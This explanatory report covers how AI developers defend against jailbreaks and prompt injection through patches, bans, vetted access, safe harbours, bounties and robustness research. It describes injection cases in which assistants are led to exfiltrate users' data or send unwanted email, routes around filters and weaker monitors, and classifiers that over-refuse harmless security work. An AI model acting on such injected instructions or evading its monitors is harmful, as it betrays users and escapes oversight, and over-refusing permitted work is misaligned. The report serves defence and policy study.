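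*Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon fixed a data leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer making links clickable. A change like this takes little work and doesn't alter the model, but it also stops users from clicking harmless links.

A design like CaMeL might also have stopped EchoLeak, because nothing in the employee's request would have called for contacting an outside server. But its designers would have had to treat displaying a link or image as an action that needs checking, since a program may request an image from a server before displaying it.

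Customers often can't make such repairs themselves. In ShadowLeak, a related attack from 2025, a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send private data from a user's Gmail account to an attacker. The data left from the servers that ran the feature, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing. The discoverers reported the flaw in June, and the exploit no longer worked by early August.

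In February 2024, a researcher found that a malicious email could make Copilot search a user's inbox and hide the results in a link, which sent the data to the attacker if the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak, a similar flaw found in 2025, also combined an outsider's email with Copilot's access to private data, but didn't require the user to click a link.

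## Terms of service, account bans and vetted access

Repairing the system around a model, as Microsoft probably did with Copilot, takes engineers' time and can deprive honest users of a feature. Forbidding an attack in the terms of service takes much less work. The rule shows users what the company expects, gives the company grounds to close an account or sue, and may deter some people. But the model behaves as it did before, so anyone willing to break the rule can still run the attack.

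A rule can also cover what customers do with a model's answers, which a filter can't. Suppose two customers each ask for 10,000 worked maths problems, one to compile a textbook and the other to train a rival model. Their requests may be identical, so a classifier can't tell the two customers apart.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version ConductAtlas dates to November 12, bans jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization". Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since July 30, ban both except within Google's testing programmes. The table also draws on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

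| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past safeguards | Forbids it, along with uninvited safety testing | Forbids it without authorisation | Forbids it outside Google's testing programmes |
| Extracting data | Forbids automated extraction of "data or Output" | Forbids scraping and harvesting beyond what the terms permit | Forbids automated access that ignores a web page's instructions to machines |
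| Reverse engineering | Forbids it as far as the law lets a contract do so | Forbids it as far as the law lets a contract do so | Forbids it as a way to get proprietary information, unless the law allows it |
| Training on outputs | Forbids it for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Forbids it for any AI model without authorisation | Forbids it for any machine-learning model |

The rules on extracting data seem to be aimed more at scraping than at extracting memorised text. OpenAI's rule still doesn't clearly cover someone typing a single prompt by hand, such as the repeated-word prompt that drew a warning from ChatGPT in 2023. Someone who tried that prompt today as an experiment would more clearly break the ban on uninvited safety testing.

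The companies differ most on the last row. A shop that trained a small spam filter on a chatbot's answers would break Google's rule as written and would need Anthropic's permission. OpenAI's rule would allow the filter because it is not a substitute for ChatGPT.

### From a logged prompt to a ban

Suppose a customer spends a week trying to get a model to write phishing emails. Any one prompt might pass for a staff training exercise, so the developer needs a record of all of them. Google keeps Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect violations, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

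Automated systems then look for violations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. OpenAI also acts on reports from users. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have violated the policy. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, block many harmless requests on purpose.

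Staff may read what the systems flag. Google reserves this for projects that look suspicious repeatedly.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and whether the user has done it before. Anthropic can warn a user, slow down or limit the account, suspend it or close it. It can also take away a single tool. For example, pre-release tests showed that a feature that lets Claude operate a computer could help spammers, so Anthropic added a way to switch the feature off for accounts with signs of misuse. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on the level of violations across the whole account, so a company can be warned because of what its users typed. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google can restrict a repeat offender's whole Google account, so the user could lose years of email as well as the chatbot.

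All three companies accept appeals, and Anthropic publishes figures. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The number of bans rose almost eightfold, and reversals rose from 3.3% of appeals to 10.6%.

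These figures can't show how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. Only about 3.5% of the bans led to an appeal, and spammers with many accounts have little reason to file one. The totals also include bans unrelated to jailbreaks, such as bans for opening an account in an unsupported country. Still, 42,000 reversals in half a year is a lot, and the higher success rate of appeals may mean that faster enforcement caused more errors.

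Some banned users come back. Anthropic forbids them to open a new account and forbids others to lend them one, but they can get a new email address in a minute. In April 2026 the company was introducing identity checks for some uses, partly to enforce its policies, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. The checks can't have reached most users by June, because Anthropic still couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals when the government restricted Fable 5.

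A company can also go to court. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes with individual users but let either side ask a court for an order to stop abuse of the service. A ban takes effect at once and costs the company almost nothing, whereas to sue, the company has to identify the user and bring the case in a court whose orders the user can't ignore.

### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to imitate them. The second model can pick up many of the first one's abilities, even if its developer never sees the first model's weights or training data. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model breaks the rules in the table.

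Google has described a growing number of distillation campaigns against Gemini, including one that used more than 100,000 prompts, according to *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it*. Many of the campaigns targeted the model's reasoning, which is useful for training a copy because it shows how to reach an answer. OpenAI's policies now forbid attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by bypassing its safeguards.

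In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026).

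Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but the companies are accused of breaking a contract, and Anthropic also accuses them of using fake accounts to do it. How much they gained is disputed. An unnamed US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

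If the accusations are true, the prohibition did not prevent copying on a very large scale. It gave the American companies grounds to close the accounts they found, but a copier keeps the answers it collected before the ban. Suing would be harder than closing accounts, since a company would have to trace thousands of accounts to a firm abroad and then enforce a judgment there.

OpenAI announced stricter rules on October 21, six weeks after the agencies' accusation. Customers may not use its models to write training tasks, grade answers or select data for a rival model, even on someone else's behalf. They may still use the models for evaluation and benchmarking, as long as the results don't later go into training a rival model. OpenAI's stated reason is that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This is a reasonable concern, though the rule also protects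 OpenAI's business.

### Vetted access

A defender's request can read just like an attacker's, so a developer can consider who sent it. Under *vetted access*, the developer blocks a capability for the public but allows it for users it has checked.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and later Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company wanted to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before similar models became widely available or reached attackers. About 200 organisations had access before the public model, Fable 5, came out in June. Anthropic has continued to pair public and restricted models since. According to Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 and Fable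 5.1 are also the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users.

Individual professionals and smaller firms can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. According to SecurityWeek, in August 2026 the programme covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models, and Mythos-class access was planned. By October it included Mythos 5.1. Users outside the programme can still use Anthropic's public models to review code for security, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but the classifiers may interrupt them if they analyse malware or test whether an exploit works.

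Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. By default, they may also work only on their own organisation's code, so a consultant who tests clients' systems has to apply separately. The company has a similar programme for the life sciences.

OpenAI launched its own version, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Liu, who enrolled in it before applying to Anthropic's programme, describes the two as similar.

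### Shut-out defenders and resold accounts

Defenders without vetted access complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, said it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. SC Media also quotes Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks, who warned that organisations in regulated industries would need to check whether the new data retention was compatible with their legal duties.

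The first two complaints are anecdotes from launch week, and Anthropic has since opened more of its models to verified professionals. Maor's point holds up better, because most vetted access also requires data retention, so a hospital's security team might pass every check and still be unable to join. Katie Moussouris's objection that most defenders will never qualify for Mythos is also weaker now that there is a second way to apply, though how much weaker depends on how many applicants Anthropic turns away.

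Vetting and bans depend on the person using an account being the person the company checked. Resellers undermine this by buying or faking accounts and selling access to anyone. In its February accusation, Anthropic described one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with some attackers using illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

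Anthropic forbids reselling Claude without permission, including by services that secretly route requests through consumer subscriptions. Since November 20, OpenAI has required its approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models.

The reports of resale are good evidence that users can get around bans, because a banned user can buy a resold account. They are weaker evidence against vetted access, since they don't show that resellers had Mythos accounts. The classifiers still apply to anyone using a resold ordinary account. An attacker may not need a vetted account anyway, since Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the UK's tests and anyone can download it. Defenders without vetted access can use it too. As such models improve, restricting Mythos protects less.

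### Researchers who break the rules

The ban on jailbreaking applies whatever the motive. A doctoral student testing whether a patch holds up has to use the same methods as a criminal, probably with many more prompts. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing applies more directly to the student's work than to the criminal's. Anthropic's exception for security research covers using Claude to test other systems with their owners' permission, but not attacks on Claude's own safeguards.

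The student could lose the account halfway through the study. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's consumer terms also agrees to cover the company's losses and legal fees if they break those terms. OpenAI and Google ask this only of businesses and organisations, which could include a university. Reporting the result can add to the risk. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three, including Anthropic's but not OpenAI's or Google's, let the reporter stay anonymous.

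*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy called a *safe harbour*, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. The legal part is a commitment not to sue researchers who follow established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and the technical part protects their accounts. The proposal needs both parts because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher whose account an automated system has closed.

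A criminal can also claim to be doing research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Independent vetting would also stop a company from admitting only the researchers it likes. But it would favour people at universities, and many jailbreaks come from hobbyists.

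Companies have since given researchers only partial protection. Google exempts work within its testing programmes, and its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) allows it to make exceptions for scientific purposes. A researcher can't rely on an exception that Google may later decide not to make. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that existing safe harbours may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, since companies often exclude these from their ordinary security channels. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic let anyone report cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model through a channel that requires no confidentiality agreement. It has no equivalent channel for jailbreaks about biological or chemical weapons.

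HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard promise in January 2026, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it and to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. If a shop adopts it for an assistant built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI could still take action against researchers who test the assistant.

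Researchers have also tried to change the law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, and a jailbreak might count as doing so. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, HackerOne and a group of AI researchers supported one for research on bias and other flaws in generative AI, but the Office recommended against it and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. This seems right about account bans, because a company can close an account whether or not the user has broken copyright law. An exemption would still have removed one possible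 ground for a lawsuit.

The companies give several reasons for keeping control over who may test their models. OpenAI grants exceptions to its usage policies case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards around it. Google has argued that jailbreaks don't belong in disclosure programmes because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments support them if a patch is enough, though Google's argument is stronger if the aim is to remove the weakness from the model. Companies could still tell researchers that testing is allowed before the weakness is removed.

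## Why blocked prompts come back in new forms

When OpenAI blocked prompts that repeated a single token, Dropbox's researchers got past the filter by repeating two tokens instead. Patches often fail like this, and researchers have offered several explanations, some of which apply only to crude filters and others of which would apply to almost any safeguard around today's language models.

### One request, endless wordings

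A filter that matches text must cover every way of writing a request. If each word in a 20-word sentence has one usable synonym, the sentence has 2^20 versions, more than a million, even before anyone translates it or puts it inside a story. This is why David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against trying to stop prompt injection with a list of known bad phrases.

The argument is stronger against lists of blocked prompts than against classifiers and refusal training, which can cover wordings that nobody listed. A new wording helps an attacker only if it gets past the safeguards and the model still gives a useful answer. In the *Rapid Response* and *PatchBench* experiments, the better repairs stopped most of the altered prompts.

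*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes automated attacks that used 7,826 harmful requests against these two recent commercial models. Attacks that obscured the wording in some fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that kept revising the prompt.

Classifiers still miss some harmful wordings, and these can account for most successful attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes an early design in which a classifier decided which prompts needed extra protection. It passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. The team then dropped the classifier and protected every request, including harmless ones. With the final design,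 refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on one test model and from 8.0% to 25.6% on the other.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Researchers often test a defence by running published jailbreaks against a model with and without the defence. A real attacker who fails will try something else, so such a test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for the majority.

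Later tests have mostly had similar results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for AI agents that browse the web. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, counting only cases where the agent completed the attacker's final goal, such as downloading a malicious file.

Bayoumi and colleagues measured how much a fixed test overstates protection. They attacked two small open models, first with one fixed prompt per harmful request and then with another model that could make up to ten attempts. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

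| Defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Safety reminder after the user's message | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| User's message marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Both, plus a check of the reply | 9.7% | 45.0% |

On Qwen, the strongest defence cut successful attacks by more than two thirds in the fixed test, but by less than half when the attacker had ten attempts. Most of the increase in successful attacks came from the extra attempts. An attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 requests against the strongest defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, which of two defences did better depended on the test.

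Some defences hold up better. The detector in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a prompt's activations change from one layer of the model to the next. On Vicuna-7B, a small older model, it caught 85% of jailbreaks designed to evade it. Earlier detectors caught almost none of the attacks tailored to them. But the same researchers designed the detector and the attack on it, so other people still need to try to break it. The 15% it missed may also be enough for an attacker who can retry.

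Developers have begun to include unfamiliar and adaptive attacks in their own tests. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training. It also ran attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt in a given budget. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. OpenAI ran these tests without its production classifiers, so the results are for the model alone.

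### Instructions and data in one stream

Classifiers and refusals rely on recognising bad text. Prompt injection is harder to stop because the same sentence can be a legitimate request from the user but an attack in an email. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of tokens.

David C compares the model to a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its special privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is using. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no reliable way to make that check. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain direct use of any tool the model can reach. David C advises against using a language model in a system that can't tolerate that risk.

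Security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s. Although the problem had a real fix, attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user, takes a similar view. It says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. OpenAI had trained a model to search for attacks and let it practise against a simulation of the browser agent. In one attack the model found, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox made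 it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

This kind of training can greatly reduce the risk. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in its automated test, up from 96.23%. Astra scored 99.99% in a test of users trying to override a developer's instructions, which OpenAI describes as saturated. A saturated test can't measure further improvement, but saturation doesn't mean the problem is solved. David C argues that developers can't guarantee resistance, and a low failure rate is compatible with that.

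### Three impossibility results

Other researchers have tried to prove that some attacks must always exist. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. The bad component has a weight α, which may be tiny but isn't zero. They also assume that the two components write differently enough for a text to be evidence of which one produced it. A prompt that resembles the bad component's writing then shifts the mixture towards that component:

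odds of the bad component after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt)

P_bad and P_good are the probabilities that the bad and good components would produce the prompt. Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad component. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad component. If further training makes the bad component 1,000 times rarer, the attacker needs only about ten more sentences. Wolf and colleagues conclude that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, a long enough prompt can bring it out.

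The theorem assumes that a model is a mixture, and real models may not divide so neatly. It also doesn't cover safeguards outside the model. A classifier might block the 30 sentences, and a developer can limit prompt length.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments that filters that judge what a text means can't catch everything harmful. The first assumes that a model can carry out any computer program given as instructions. No method can decide, for every program, whether its output will have a given meaning, so no filter can decide this for every prompt. The second assumes that the user and the model share a code the filter can't read. A forbidden reply can then look the same to the filter as a permitted one. The third is that a user can ask for several harmless pieces and assemble something harmful from them. The researchers conclude that developers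 should treat this as a security problem and control what people can get from a model, instead of relying on a filter to recognise every harmful text.

The first argument has little bearing on deployed systems, because it depends on computations of unlimited length. A real model's reply has limited length, and a filter can read it once it is finished. A filter can also block all unreadable text, though this also blocks some honest uses of encoding. Splitting a request into pieces is a more practical problem, since a filter that checks each conversation separately doesn't have access to what the user asked in another one. OpenAI now monitors more context for users it considers high-risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). That won't help if the pieces are spread across different accounts or different companies' models.

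The most recent of the three results comes from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model. The proof also relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, including the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A model might have enough computing power to open such a puzzle when its filter doesn't. The researchers prove that, for some language models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the output is just as impractical. They conclude that filters outside the model can't be enough to make it safe.

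The proof applies to models constructed for it, so it doesn't follow that Claude or GPT can be attacked this way. It also doesn't cover the probes that Anthropic and Google use, since these read the results of the model's own computation. It is still a reason to be careful with external filters that use much less computing power than the model, which is why developers like them.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

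None of these proofs says how many attempts an attacker would need. Suppose a block fails 1% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The block stops all of 100 attempts with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one attempt succeeds about 63% of the time. For a failure rate p and n attempts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate of the block | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
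|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a developer makes the block fail a tenth as often, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This may deter a person typing prompts by hand, but it matters much less to someone running a script.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some requests are easier to get through than others. In an extreme case, a 1% failure rate could mean that the block always fails for one request in 100 and never fails for the other 99. Someone who wanted one of the 99 could try forever without success. The results of Bayoumi and colleagues fall between this extreme and full independence. With a defence in place, a single prompt succeeded 9.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed for about 64% of requests,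 but the attacker succeeded on 45%. Without a defence, the same calculation gives 98%, and the actual figure was 74%.

Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Learning made little difference in these experiments, but the attacker was a small model that remembered only its last six attempts. A skilled person would probably learn more.

Bans work in the developer's favour. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failed attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban. The chance of success before a ban is then

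0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

This is far below 63%, even if the attacker was willing to make thousands of attempts. But with six accounts that the developer can't link to each other, the chance rises to about 67%, so a ban works best when it is hard to open or buy another account. As a milder measure than a ban, OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. A suspicious series of failures can therefore make the next attempt less likely to work.

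Bans do little against indirect prompt injection, because the sender of a malicious email doesn't need an account with the AI company. The sender may also not care whose assistant the email hijacks. If real attacks worked as often as those in OpenAI's test, an email processed by 1,000 assistants would hijack, on average, about 38 of them at the older failure rate and about two at Astra's. OpenAI's automated attacker is probably better than most criminals, so the real numbers may be lower.

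### Regressions between versions

A blocked prompt can start working again without any effort from an attacker. Fixes in ordinary software usually carry over to the next version with the rest of the code, but a refusal has no line of code to carry over, and further training can weaken it. Similarly, repairing a model with a second learned prefix weakened the first repair.

OpenAI found a possible case of this when it tested GPT-5.2 with known jailbreaks. The reasoning version did better than its predecessor, but the faster version, gpt-5.2-instant, did worse than gpt-5.1-instant. OpenAI traced some of the apparent failures to errors by the automated grader, so the real decline was smaller than the measured one. gpt-5.2-instant still did better than an October 2025 version of GPT-5.

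Companies look for such declines with *regression tests*, which rerun old jailbreaks on each new model. OpenAI did this for Astra with the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods. This is useful, but it is another fixed test, so it can show that an old prompt still fails without showing whether a variation would work.

Improving the model can also open a gap in the safeguards around it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. A more capable model may understand more of these, so developers may have to upgrade the monitor too. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. It attributes robustness mostly to how much work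 a company puts into its safeguards.

### Open weights after release

A company that runs its own model can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. Businesses that host the model for others may update their copies, which protects their ordinary customers, but an attacker has good reason to keep the vulnerable version.

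A patched version may not stop an attacker for long. The UK AI Security Institute reports that simple techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. In its tests, experts got past the safeguards of open models much faster than those of the best-defended closed models. Bans don't apply to private copies, so the owner can make as many attempts as the hardware allows.

The developer's best opportunity is therefore to keep dangerous material out of the training data before release. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that such filtering was effective and selective in open models of proteins, but might not survive further training. This is consistent with the experiments on filtered language models described earlier.

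### Making attacks expensive

The best reply to all these arguments is that a patch doesn't have to be perfect. Manufacturers rate safes by how long a skilled burglar with good tools would need to open them, and a safe is good enough if it stays shut until a guard arrives. Anthropic makes a similar case for Fable 5. It suspects that no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. It aims to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and keep other jailbreaks narrow, while monitoring use closely enough to stop successful attacks quickly.

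There is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaking harder. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks that would get help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system using a publicly known weakness, but over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the later one using a new technique. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

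But the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then, and progress was uneven. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and requests outside biology were often much easier to get through. In spring 2026, the institute took six hours to produce a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. That isn't directly comparable with the seven hours because it concerns a different kind of misuse. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version.

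Fable 5 may be harder to jailbreak. Anthropic says that before the model's release, the institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. At the end of June 2026, the company said nobody had yet found one.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The researchers automatically combined known jailbreak techniques, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. In July 2026, finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one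 with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

These estimates are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. $14,000 would deter a curious teenager but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

Seven hours of expert work may also overstate the protection, because only one person has to do it. Anyone who gets a copy of the jailbreak can then use it until the developer blocks it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to patch quickly even when the underlying weakness remains, since each patch forces attackers to find another jailbreak.

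Automation could reduce the effort needed to find new jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can automate the search too, and they have more computing power than most attackers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips to look for universal jailbreaks.

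Safeguards can be valuable even if they only delay attackers. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but few attackers can use it. During that time, defenders can repair software or prepare for new threats. The buffer lasts only until a less protected model has the same capability.

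## What bug bounty programmes accept, and how severity is scored

Many companies run *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders who report flaws. Most AI companies' bounties work like those for ordinary software. They pay for a flaw that exposes another user's data, but usually not for a prompt that makes a model write something forbidden. OpenAI and Anthropic make an exception for universal jailbreaks that could help someone build a biological weapon.

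### From submission to payment

Anthropic runs its security bounty through HackerOne. Suppose a researcher discovers that a file in a shared project can make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, send the user's passwords to a stranger. Under the rules Anthropic published on HackerOne in May 2026, the researcher must describe the steps and supply a working demonstration, and can expect an acknowledgement within three business days.

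Staff check whether the report is in scope. This one probably is, because the flaw lets an outsider steal a user's data. A report that Claude had written a racist joke would be out of scope, and the rules direct such reports to an email address instead. OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety, and its staff may move a report from one to the other (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI, 2026).

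Next, the staff try to reproduce the flaw. Brown and Jaycox (2024), writing about Google's programme in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, say this is harder than with ordinary software. Closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and further training can make a flaw disappear and later return. Sometimes even a clear video isn't enough. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, a reviewer who tries it 20 times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing, and then can't tell whether the report is wrong or the attempts were unlucky.

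The staff also look for duplicates. Anthropic pays only for the first report it can reproduce, and it pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. In May 2026 it was already working on a broad fix for attacks that make Claude Code run commands without the user's permission, and it warned researchers that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates. This is reasonable if the fix removes the cause, but someone who finds a new exploit in the meantime may earn nothing.

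The reward then depends mainly on severity. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security bounties for medium, high and critical flaws, on average more than quadrupling the midpoints of the ranges. As Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the company pays extra for high-quality reports, since a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug. Regular contributors also earn loyalty bonuses. At the low end, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that only leads it to describe a risk in its documentation.

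Anthropic may reject AI-written reports without further investigation if they are false or purely theoretical. Such reports have become a serious burden. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities in its open-source software bounty after automated submissions rose sharply. Many were invalid, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Google had already complained in March about reports of bugs that AI had made up.

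### The programmes compared

The table gives the date of the rules or announcement where known. The amounts for OpenAI's safety bounty come from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and those for its biology bounty come from OpenAI's *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). The figures for Google come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes its paid jailbreak programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe Anthropic's unpaid channel and the rules at Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

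| Programme | What it accepts, and the highest reward | Other jailbreaks and forbidden content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security (November 2026) | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT. $30,000 for critical flaws, $100,000 for exceptional ones, $172,000 with bonuses | May pass safety issues to the safety bounty |
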